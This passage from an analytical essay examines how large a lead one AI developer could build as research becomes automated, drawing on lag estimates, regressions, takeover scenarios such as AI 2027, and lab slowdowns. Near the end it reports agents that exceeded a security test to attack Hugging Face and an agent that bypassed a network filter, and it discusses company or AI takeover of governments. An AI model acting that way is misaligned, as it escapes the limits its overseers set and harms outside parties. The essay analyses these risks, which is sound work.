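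It is unclear how much of this was independent discovery. OpenAI's release had shown that the approach worked, and if OpenAI's claim about DeepSeek's training data is true, distillation contributed. The approach was also a large idea behind a public product, so this case is weak evidence of how long a laboratory could keep a thousand small improvements secret.

### How much two laboratories' finds would overlap

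Suppose there are 1,000 possible improvements, all equally easy to find, and one laboratory finds 300 at random and another finds 200. Each of the second laboratory's improvements has a 30% chance of being among the first's, so the two share about 60. That leaves about 240 that only the first laboratory has and about 140 that only the second has.

The overlap does not reduce the leader's advantage, because shared gains help both developers equally. The leader is still 100 gains ahead, which makes it about 2.7 times as efficient as its rival if each gain is worth 1%. But the overlap does affect how much the two could learn from each other. If they pooled their discoveries, both would have 440 gains, so even the leader would benefit from a trade.

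Laboratories are unlikely to search at random. Agents trained on similar data will probably try similar things first, especially if the follower rents the leader's public model. In the extreme case, all 200 of the follower's gains are among the leader's 300. The leader's advantage is the same as before, but the follower now has nothing to offer in exchange. Hanson expected ideas to spread partly because competitors would swap them, and similar agents could make such swaps less likely.

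Rediscovery closes the gap when the gains begin to run out. Suppose that both laboratories search the same pool of 1,000 at random, and that the leader always does twice as much searching as the follower:

| Gains the follower has found | Gains the leader has found | Gains in common | Leader's efficiency advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 360 | 72 | 4.9 times |
| 500 | 750 | 375 | 12 times |
| 800 | 960 | 768 | 4.9 times |
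| 950 | 998 | 948 | 1.6 times |

The leader's advantage rises and then falls, even though nothing leaks and the leader never slows down. It spends more and more of its effort searching a nearly exhausted pool of improvements, while the follower finds the ones the leader found earlier. METR's speedrun agents, whose returns fell sharply after the first few thousand dollars of spending, may have been searching a small pool like this.

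In practice, the pool of possible improvements would not stay fixed. A new architecture or a larger training run makes new improvements possible, and the leader may reach them first. If each new pool opens before the follower has worked through the old one, the leader can keep its lead near the maximum. The lead also depends on how hard the remaining improvements are to find. Rivals will soon find the easy ones themselves, but only a laboratory with enough chips for very large training runs can rediscover an improvement that shows up only in such runs.

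Faster agents shorten the time an improvement stays secret if the follower has them too. A follower with a 2% chance each month of finding a particular improvement would need almost three years to have an even chance of finding it. If faster agents raised the monthly chance to 20%, it would need about three months. But if the leader's research also became ten times faster, the leader would make about as much progress in those three months as it used to make in nearly three years, so the secret would be worth about as much as before.

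## How long have leads lasted, and how much progress has been private?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024. Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted slightly more than three months. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

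Companies have led for longer than their individual models, because a company keeps its lead when it replaces its own best model. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI held the record for more than six months, first with o1-mini and then with o1, from September 2024 until Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025.

A change in which company leads can also mean very little. In a table from May 2026, Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 156.1 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155.1. All four came out between mid-February and mid-April, and each score has a margin of error of several points. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 1.5-point gap between Google and Meta equals about six weeks of progress. Four companies had almost equally good public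 models that spring, much as Hanson would have expected.

The lead has not moved between countries in the same way. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the index from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from an American developer. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most estimates of the time lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) describes a common method, which is to take a new open model's score, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two releases.

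Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the institute's findings on general ability and narrower skills by date. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured open-weight models' lag in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

| Who measured the lag | What they tested | How far behind open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
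| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, two models released in 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Followers used to take longer to catch up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Meta's Llama 3 405B was the first to match it. DeepSeek's R1 then arrived only four months after o1-preview.

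AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and also tested them on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests.

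AISI also warns that the shorter lag may not last. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch's newer figure of 6 to 7 months is for GLM-5.3, a later model from the same company. It comes from different tests, so it does not show that the lag grew over the summer.

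The general figure of four months may be too short. Epoch reported that open-weight models were 8 points behind on average over the same period, and the frontier usually takes about seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch compared the gap to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The frontier moves in jumps and the scores are uncertain, so the lag in months and the gap in points need not agree exactly. Epoch also warns that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look better than they are. If the makers of open-weight models do this more than others, the true lag is longer.

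The capability gap may have grown even though the lag has hardly changed. On Epoch's May 2026 scores, Alibaba's Qwen3, one of the strongest open-weight models of summer 2025, was about 4 points behind GPT-5. By late April 2026, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was nearly 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that 6.5 points correspond to a 2.7-fold difference in effective training compute, which would mean the gap grew from about twofold to more than threefold. The margins of error are wide enough that the increase could be partly chance.

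Other tests show a similar contrast. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several hard benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, according to yaroslavvb. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

### A narrowing gap on a different test

LM Arena offers another way to compare models, based on user votes. People put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* used these ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations.

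Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%. Part of this could be because companies filled the top places with several versions of one model. But the number of different developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold.

The same study's regression, described earlier, shows that developers improve more where they are further behind. When a developer's gap to the best rival in a category such as coding or creative writing was 10 points larger, its next model improved by 4.8 points more in that category. The relationship was clearly positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test.

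Observational data cannot establish that the pattern is causal, but if it is, a new release makes up for almost half of any extra weakness. Voters can also reward only the differences they notice. Two models that both answer an everyday question well will split the votes, even if only one of them could do a week's programming unaided.

### Why the choice of measure matters

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain how a gap between developers can close on one measure while widening on another. They compare a frontier developer, which multiplies its spending on training every year, with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from cheaper chips and shared improvements in algorithms, so their effective computing power grows exponentially, but the frontier developer's grows faster.

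If a measure has a ceiling, like the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, the developer on a fixed budget catches up with the frontier developer in the long run, because both approach the ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues call such measures "meek". Most measures without a ceiling are "mighty", meaning that the gap between the two developers remains or grows. The exceptions are measures that rise extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

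The same systems can produce both results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mistake ruins a task of many steps, and that two developers' models both start with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step. Each year, the follower halves this chance and the leader cuts it to a quarter of its previous value.

| Year | Follower's success on a 100-step task | Leader's success on a 100-step task | Longest task the follower completes half the time | Longest task the leader completes half the time |
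|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| 1 | 61% | 78% | 138 steps | 277 steps |
| 3 | 88% | 98% | about 550 steps | about 4,400 steps |
| 5 | 97% | 99.9% | about 2,200 steps | about 71,000 steps |

Over five years, the gap in success rates grows to 17 percentage points and then shrinks to 3, while the leader goes from no advantage in task length to handling tasks 32 times as long. Fogelson and colleagues found the same pattern in a rough projection from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The gap in task length kept growing, while the gap in success rates on tasks of four minutes, one hour and four hours eventually closed.

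The narrowing on LM Arena and the possible widening on Epoch's index need not contradict each other. Someone who wants help with a letter will soon find little difference between the leading model and a cheap one. A laboratory that uses agents for research cares about how long and difficult a task its agents can finish, which is closer to a measure without a ceiling.

Followers catch up in this model because Fogelson and colleagues assume by default that every developer benefits from each gain in hardware and algorithms. They acknowledge that a frontier company might keep some of its gains to itself, and that cheaper models could then improve much more slowly. On a measure with a ceiling, the follower would still catch up eventually unless shared progress stopped completely. That can take a long time, because under a standard scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times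 as much training compute.

### Looking for the "secret sauce"

How much of the progress so far has been private? Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure it. (Thompson is also one of the authors of *Two AI Metrics Diverged*.) They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and the amount of computation used to train it. They then fitted one equation to all of them:

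log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a score of 50% counts as 0 and a score of 80% as about 1.4. The period effect is the gain over time shared by all developers. The developer effect is how much better than expected a company's models do on average, given their compute and release period. The remainder is specific to one model.

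Each effect can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. Tenfold more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. At the same compute, models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first, which ended in September 2023. The study therefore estimates that shared progress was equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute. The estimate for the middle period is just as high, so the regression finds no further shared gain after that. Companies may have begun to publish less, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

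Mertens and colleagues calculated how much each part contributed to two kinds of progress, in log-odds:

| Source of the change | Best model: Meta's Llama 2 70B (30%) to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (85%) | Smallest model scoring at least 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
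| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, which would have been enough on its own to produce the whole improvement. Compute accounts for 80% to 90% of how well the best models perform. In small models, the improvement came from better methods. The compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and private and shared methods contributed about equally.

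Across all 809 models, differences between developers explained 14% to 18% of the variation in score, compute explained 32%, and nearly half remained unexplained. A typical small developer would have needed about 61 times as much compute to match Microsoft and Nvidia's scores, but only 2.3 times as much to match DeepSeek's. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay ahead without more compute than its rivals, but that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume.

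The 80% to 90% figure applies to the improvement in the best models over two years when compute grew enormously, not to the difference between two laboratories at the same moment. If both laboratories spend about the same on compute, any difference between their models must come from other factors, even if those factors contributed little to the improvement over the two years.

### What a developer effect can show

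A developer effect shows that a company's models do better than their compute and date predict, but the company need not have a secret. It may have better data or more skilled engineers, or may use a published method that others have been slow to adopt. It may also have distilled its small models from a larger one, which makes them look very efficient, partly because the study leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A company that tuned its models for this kind of test would look efficient too.

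The study provides little evidence about the companies that matter most here. Its estimate for OpenAI is a tenfold advantage over small developers, but the true figure could be anywhere from a fifth to several hundred times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are nearly as uncertain. The study's strong evidence of a secret sauce comes from companies that made many small open-weight models, such as Microsoft. The compute figures for the largest closed models are estimates from a single website. When Mertens and colleagues left those models out, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

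Some private improvements would not appear as developer effects, because the study measures compute by the number of calculations, not by their cost. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel in Gemini's training, which let Google do the same calculations in less time. If Google spent the savings on a larger run, the regression would attribute the better model to compute rather than to private engineering.

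The regression also estimates a single developer effect for the whole period. If a company was ordinary in 2023 but had built up many private methods by 2025, the estimate would average its advantage over those years and leave the change over time as unexplained variation. That variation is large. After adjusting for release date, models from the same developer differ about 41-fold in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experiments, specialisation and changes in a company's methods could all contribute.

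A moderate private lead would be hard to spot in such data. In the earlier example, a laboratory with 300 private gains of 1% was 2.7 times as efficient as one with 200. By the study's equation, that advantage raises a score of 80% to about 85%. Two models from the same company often differ by more than that.

### The record as a guide to automated research

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a time when people did most of the research. Mertens and colleagues studied models released by March 2025 and excluded reasoning models, the most important new method of those years. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026. The lag estimates from summer and autumn 2026 are the first that could reflect much automation, and they come from different tests over a few months. They do not yet show a leader getting further ahead in time, but they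 cannot rule out that this has begun.

Every estimate also uses the date when a company released a model, but a private lead depends on when the company's own researchers could first use it. If the leader works with a model for three months before releasing it and a follower releases its own at once, a measured lag of four months means a true lag of seven. If both hold their models back for equally long, the measured lag is right. Companies have more reason to hold back models that speed up research, so this error may grow as research is automated.

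A lag that stays the same in months also becomes a larger capability gap if progress speeds up. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a four-month lag is just under 5 points, or about a twofold difference in effective compute. If automation doubled the pace, the same lag would be more than 9 points, or about a fourfold difference.

The record is more useful for judging where the competitors would start. If agents took over most research while developers were in roughly their 2026 positions, the leading American company would probably be only weeks ahead of its nearest American rivals, at least in released models. The best open-weight developers, most of them Chinese, would be four to seven months behind.

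## How large a lead would leave one developer dominant?

A developer can be ahead of every rival without being able to dominate them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to allow domination. Sytsma quotes his definition, which requires technology and other strengths great enough for "complete world domination". The term applies even if the developer is too cautious or too decent to use its advantage. The outcome would still be unipolar, because its rivals together could no longer check it.

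### How the necessary lead might shrink

Nobody has measured how large a lead a developer would need to become dominant, so Kokotajlo turned to military history for a comparison. He imagined rating countries' ability to wage war on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He argued that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and in an air battle between planes built thirty years apart, only ammunition would limit the newer side.

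On this argument, a thirty-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era. Kokotajlo conjectured that the lead needed shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, so that 3 years would be enough in a takeoff ten times faster, and 0.3 years in one a hundred times faster. The last row of the table extends the same rule beyond his range.

| Speed of progress compared with the Industrial Revolution | Lead equivalent to 30 years |
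|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years |
| 30 times | 1 year |
| 60 times | 6 months |
| 100 times | just under 4 months |
| 220 times | 7 weeks |

Kokotajlo's scenario left the leading project six months ahead, which he compared to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. That looks like a mistake, because if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would equal a decisive 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast. The median recent model has stayed on top for seven weeks, and a lead of that length would be decisive only if progress were more than 200 times as fast.

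If the conjecture is right, a lead of constant length can become decisive as progress speeds up. A follower that stays three months behind would be safe at ten times the industrial speed but defenceless at 120 times, because the leader would make far more progress in those three months.

One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 depended on trade and industry that did not exist in 1910, so its tanks would soon have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo answered that Germany would have conquered western Europe first and used the industry there. The reader doubted that the factories of 1910 could have supplied enough fuel and steel. He also pointed to the American invasion of Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from a war that ended in 1989. The United States had roughly the thirty-year advantage Kokotajlo described, but still suffered a political defeat.

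The objection about supplies is more serious for AI, because automated research may speed up software much more than it speeds up factories. A laboratory whose ideas were thirty years ahead would not have had thirty extra years to build ships. Its advantage would be greatest where the weapon is software, as in hacking, or where its AI could persuade people who already control ships and factories.

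### A company or a country

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, supplied the premise that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and win a war easily, and expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated. He thought a company was far less likely to pull ahead in this way.

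One of his reasons was that if AI was already transforming the economy, much of the world's spending would go on computers and the other things AI needs. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would therefore account for a large part of world spending, and at that size it would be a coalition of states. His other reason was that companies let others use their technology because the income pays for further development, so a project that refused to sell would end up with less technology than its ordinary competitors. If its inventions made it far more productive than everyone else, it could win just by selling products.

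Kokotajlo expected investors to be patient for a few years, but he replied that a government could support a secretive project for longer by taxing the whole economy. The project would use every public idea and publish none of its own. He also doubted that a company could take over the world by selling products, since it would attract attention and others would nationalise, tax or copy it.

Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument, which had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, and then suggested that he and Christiano had been talking past each other. He imagined a company taking over the American government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps some underhand methods, rather than fighting the United States. By then, the company's own AI systems would probably have taken over the company.

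He guessed that 30% of the relevant research, done in one company from the start of the takeoff, would probably be enough, but he gave no calculation. The figure also does not show how much of the other 70% rivals could use, or how much the company would depend on a government for electricity, land and permission to build. Christiano's point about scale is weaker against a company that wins control of a state than against one that has to outspend the state.

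### Dominance through the economy

Sytsma studied a slower route to dominance, a *decisive economic advantage*, in which a lead keeps widening by itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. Sytsma leaves open whether such an advantage would bring political or military dominance.

The model follows the gaps between two blocs in technology, in deployment and in hardware, meaning the chips and data centres that run the AI. The technology equation appeared earlier in this account. With a few letters changed for simplicity, and again leaving out temporary head starts, the other two are:

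change in the deployment gap = *ρ* × (technology gap) − *d* × (deployment gap) − *τ* × (deployment gap in excess of the hardware gap)

change in the hardware gap = *μ* × (income gap) − *h* × (hardware gap)

Here *d* and *h* are the rates at which the gaps would fade by themselves as the follower adopts AI and builds data centres. The *τ* term applies only when the leader wants to deploy more than its chips allow, and *μ* measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware.

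Gaps close if imitation and catch-up investment are stronger than the leader's feedback loops. Besides the two loops already described, self-improving technology and learning from wide use, the model has a third that runs through hardware, so a shortage of chips does not necessarily protect the follower. The leader can spend its extra income on hardware, which allows wider use, which improves the technology and raises income again. With quickly adjusting investment, this loop widens the gap when

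*β* × *μ* > *f* × (*h* − *μ*),

where *β* is how much wider use improves the technology and *f* is the rate at which the technology gap would otherwise fade. If *f* is 0.1 a year, *h* is 0.2 and *μ* is 0.1, the gap grows whenever *β* is above 0.1. If ordinary capital, such as factories and machines, responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to open, but where chips are plentiful Sytsma found that this delay does not stop it.

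Sytsma then simulated twenty years thousands of times with randomly chosen values. The gaps closed in slightly more than a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. With a tenth of its income, such a leader could spend ten times the follower's entire annual output on hardware each year.

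Self-improving technology was present in 96% of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap. Only 82 runs got there without it, nearly all through hardware investment. The median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with self-improving technology and about 14.5 years without it, though a few runs with it took only three years.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma drew the values from. He drew the strength of technology's feedback on itself evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in five-eighths of the draws before the simulation started. For *β* and *ρ*, which have no historical precedent, the range was 0 to 1, which gives an average product of 0.25. The product of the two fading rates that hold this loop back was at most about 0.11. The simulations therefore show how a permanent gap could arise, but not how likely one is.

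The model also assumes that AI can replace any worker and does its work reliably, and it leaves out allies and other third parties. To do as well as one of the model's blocs, a company would need to keep a similar share of the gains while its customers, suppliers and government all tried to get some.

### The leader in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might gain such a lead. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. By early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without its AI agents. This multiplier rises to 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March, when OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an agent that codes better than any person. Together they match 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed.

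The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which accounted for about half of AI progress when they wrote. The rest came from more computing power. If progress from computing power continues at the same pace, a multiplier of 4 makes overall progress about 2.5 times as fast. The evidence from Anthropic in 2026 is consistent with less than a twofold speed-up.

OpenBrain does not need most of the world's chips to be dominant. In 2026 it uses $200 billion of the $1 trillion of AI computing hardware in use worldwide, or a fifth, and 6 of the 38 gigawatts of power, or about a sixth. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company is about six months behind. After the Chinese government merges the country's AI research, one group has almost half of China's chips, but still only about a third as much computing power as OpenBrain.

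Even in a scenario about a runaway leader, a rival gets the leader's best model for research within weeks. OpenBrain keeps its January 2027 model, Agent-2, for its own research, but Chinese spies steal the weights in February. OpenBrain still has more chips and its later improvements.

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, calls the part after 2026 much less certain. It estimates that the step from a good research engineer to an AI better than people at everything could take five times as long as in the story, or a fifth of the time. Its forecast for a fully capable AI coder has since been pushed back by about a year and a half.

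### Two or three leaders

Instead of one dominant developer or many comparable ones, there could be two or three closed laboratories far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo thought that if weaker projects did form alliances, the result would probably be two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argued that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominated the frontier in September 2026 and that others would find it hard to catch up. He cited revenue, benchmark scores and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. But Google and Meta were almost level with both in Epoch AI's public scores that May.

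Suppose two laboratories trade first place every few weeks while everyone else is a year behind. If progress ran at thirty times the industrial speed, each would be dominant over the rest by Kokotajlo's yardstick, but neither would be dominant over the other. The outcome is multipolar only because the two compete. If they merged or agreed on what they wanted, the others could no longer check them.

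In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (80,000 Hours, 2025), Kokotajlo said that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AI systems, about ten "minds" might decide almost everything. Customers might see many competing services, but a few systems with a few sets of values would do nearly all the work.

### Governments, coalitions and customers

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because the government is almost the only actor that could still stop it. Officials discuss nationalising the company, but the president decides against it. After China steals one of OpenBrain's models, the government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team.

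Nationalisation would end the company's independence but not necessarily the lead. The research would continue under a state, which also has an army, a tax system and the power to make other laboratories share what they know. Christiano thought a major state could plausibly pull ahead, so nationalisation might make a unipolar outcome more likely.

A rival state might act before the lead becomes decisive. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, considers what might happen if China expected the United States to reach superintelligence three months earlier. China might attack American data centres, or the two countries might agree on a shared, peaceful project. A three-month lead could therefore be dangerous to its holder even if it would have been enough to win.

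Weaker developers could also pool their research, but Kokotajlo thought they would struggle to keep it from the leader. A coalition that covers much of the world has more people who might leak or sell its secrets than a single laboratory does. To exclude the leader, the members would need something like a universal embargo, and he thought a group with that much political power could simply shut the leader down.

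Sytsma tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest package, which included controls on chips and on the expansion of data centres, prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without self-improving technology, but in only 12% of those with it. Weak measures taken early generally worked better than strong ones taken late. These figures assume the controls have the effects Sytsma assigned to them, which real export controls may not.

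Selling to customers erodes a lead more gradually. The revenue pays for chips, but serving customers also takes up chips, and competitors can learn from the products sold. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing, so it depends on investors even while it leads. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company that has made such promises will find it harder to keep its best models to itself for long.

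### Slowing down on purpose

A leader can also give up some of its lead to make its systems safer. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes a July 2026 petition in which staff of the leading laboratories asked for the ability to pace frontier development. Anthropic supported it, and its chief executive and several co-founders signed.

That month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents went beyond a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

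In September an agent in another training run got round a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI responded by pausing other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

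If a leading developer stops all research for two weeks while its rivals carry on at their own pace, its lead shrinks by about two weeks, which is a lot for a company only weeks ahead. OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its research, so it probably set the company back by less. The September pause went further because its ban on tool use also stopped the best models from working as research agents. OpenAI's use of agents still grew despite the pauses, with its agents running for far longer per human workday in November than in mid-August.

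Withholding a model from release keeps it from competitors and may lengthen the company's private lead if its own staff keep using it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, endorsed slowing down but expected research to continue. He said companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public.

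Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and asked companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that those countries' governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic unilaterally committed to having outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

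Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. No laboratory has a lead that long. If a leader worked at half speed for two years while its rivals continued as before, it would make one year's progress and lose a year of its lead. That is more than the four to seven months that separate the best open-weight models from the frontier. Followers would slow down too if they got most of their progress from the leader. In Gan's scenario they do, but a leader that stops completely still loses its whole lead in 12 months.

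This explains why Amodei wanted other companies to join, and why he combined his proposal with limits on chip exports to China and measures against model theft and distillation. Those restrictions would make it safer for American companies to slow down, but would also lengthen those companies' lead over anyone outside the agreement. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins.

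Karpf objected that the call to slow down came from the company currently in the lead, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that when many developers can build powerful AI, much depends on whether each is willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A legal requirement matters most while leads are short, because a developer that is only a few weeks ahead may soon lose its lead if it alone holds back.
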